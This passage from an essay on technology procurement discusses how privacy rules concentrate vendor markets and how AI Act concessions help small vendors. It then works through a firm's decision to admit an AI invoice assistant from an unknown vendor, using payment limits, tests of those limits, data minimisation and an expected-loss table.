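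Some evidence suggests that privacy rules can push buyers toward well-known vendors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the outside technology vendors that websites used before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for users in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. A website that may have to answer for its vendors' conduct, and can't easily check it, has a reason to stay with a few large, well-known vendors, even though the GDPR doesn't require this.

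The EU has tried to reduce the burden of the AI Act on smaller companies. Orrick reports that the July amendments extend several concessions to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either annual revenue of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million. They can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. Smaller vendors also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop a system under an authority's supervision. These concessions lower the cost of showing that a system complies, but a hospital that buys the system could still ask for more evidence.

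A firm can help new vendors most by not asking for certificates it doesn't need. If the firm enforces the payment limits and the approval step itself, the vendor doesn't have to prove anything about them. The firm can't check data retention itself, so an audit is worth requiring there, but only if the vendor receives data that would do real damage if the wrong people got it.

### The firm's decision on the invoice assistant

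The firm can now decide whether to admit the assistant from the unknown vendor. It sets the payment limits at its bank, restricts the assistant to one mail folder, and has the payment system hold any payment above $500. An employee spends an afternoon attempting payments that should fail, and all of them fail, so the firm doesn't need to rely on the vendor's reputation for these requirements.

For retention, suppose that a vendor that secretly keeps invoices has a 10% chance per year of leaking them, and that a leak of full invoices would cost the firm $50,000. If the firm's gateway sent only the order number, amount and due date, with a code in place of the supplier's name, a leak might cost $5,000. Using the violation rates above, the expected losses are:

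| Option | Chance that the vendor keeps invoices | Cost of a leak | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown vendor, declaration only, full invoices | 20% | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Vendor from the list with one violator, full invoices | 10% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Unknown vendor with an audit, full invoices | 6.5% | $50,000 | $325 |
| Unknown vendor, declaration only, extracts | 20% | $5,000 | $100 |

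Sending less reduces the expected loss more than the audit or the list does. It also helps if the vendor is honest but intruders break in before the 24 hours are up. These figures are guesses, but the options would rank the same unless the extracts are much more sensitive than the firm thinks.

The firm therefore approves the assistant for a year and gives it only invoice extracts. The contract requires the vendor and its subcontractors to delete the data within 24 hours. The vendor must also tell the firm about any court order to preserve data, if it may lawfully do so. If the vendor later asks for full invoices, for example so that the assistant can detect a changed account number, it must first supply a recent audit report that covers its subcontractors and describes a search of a restored backup.
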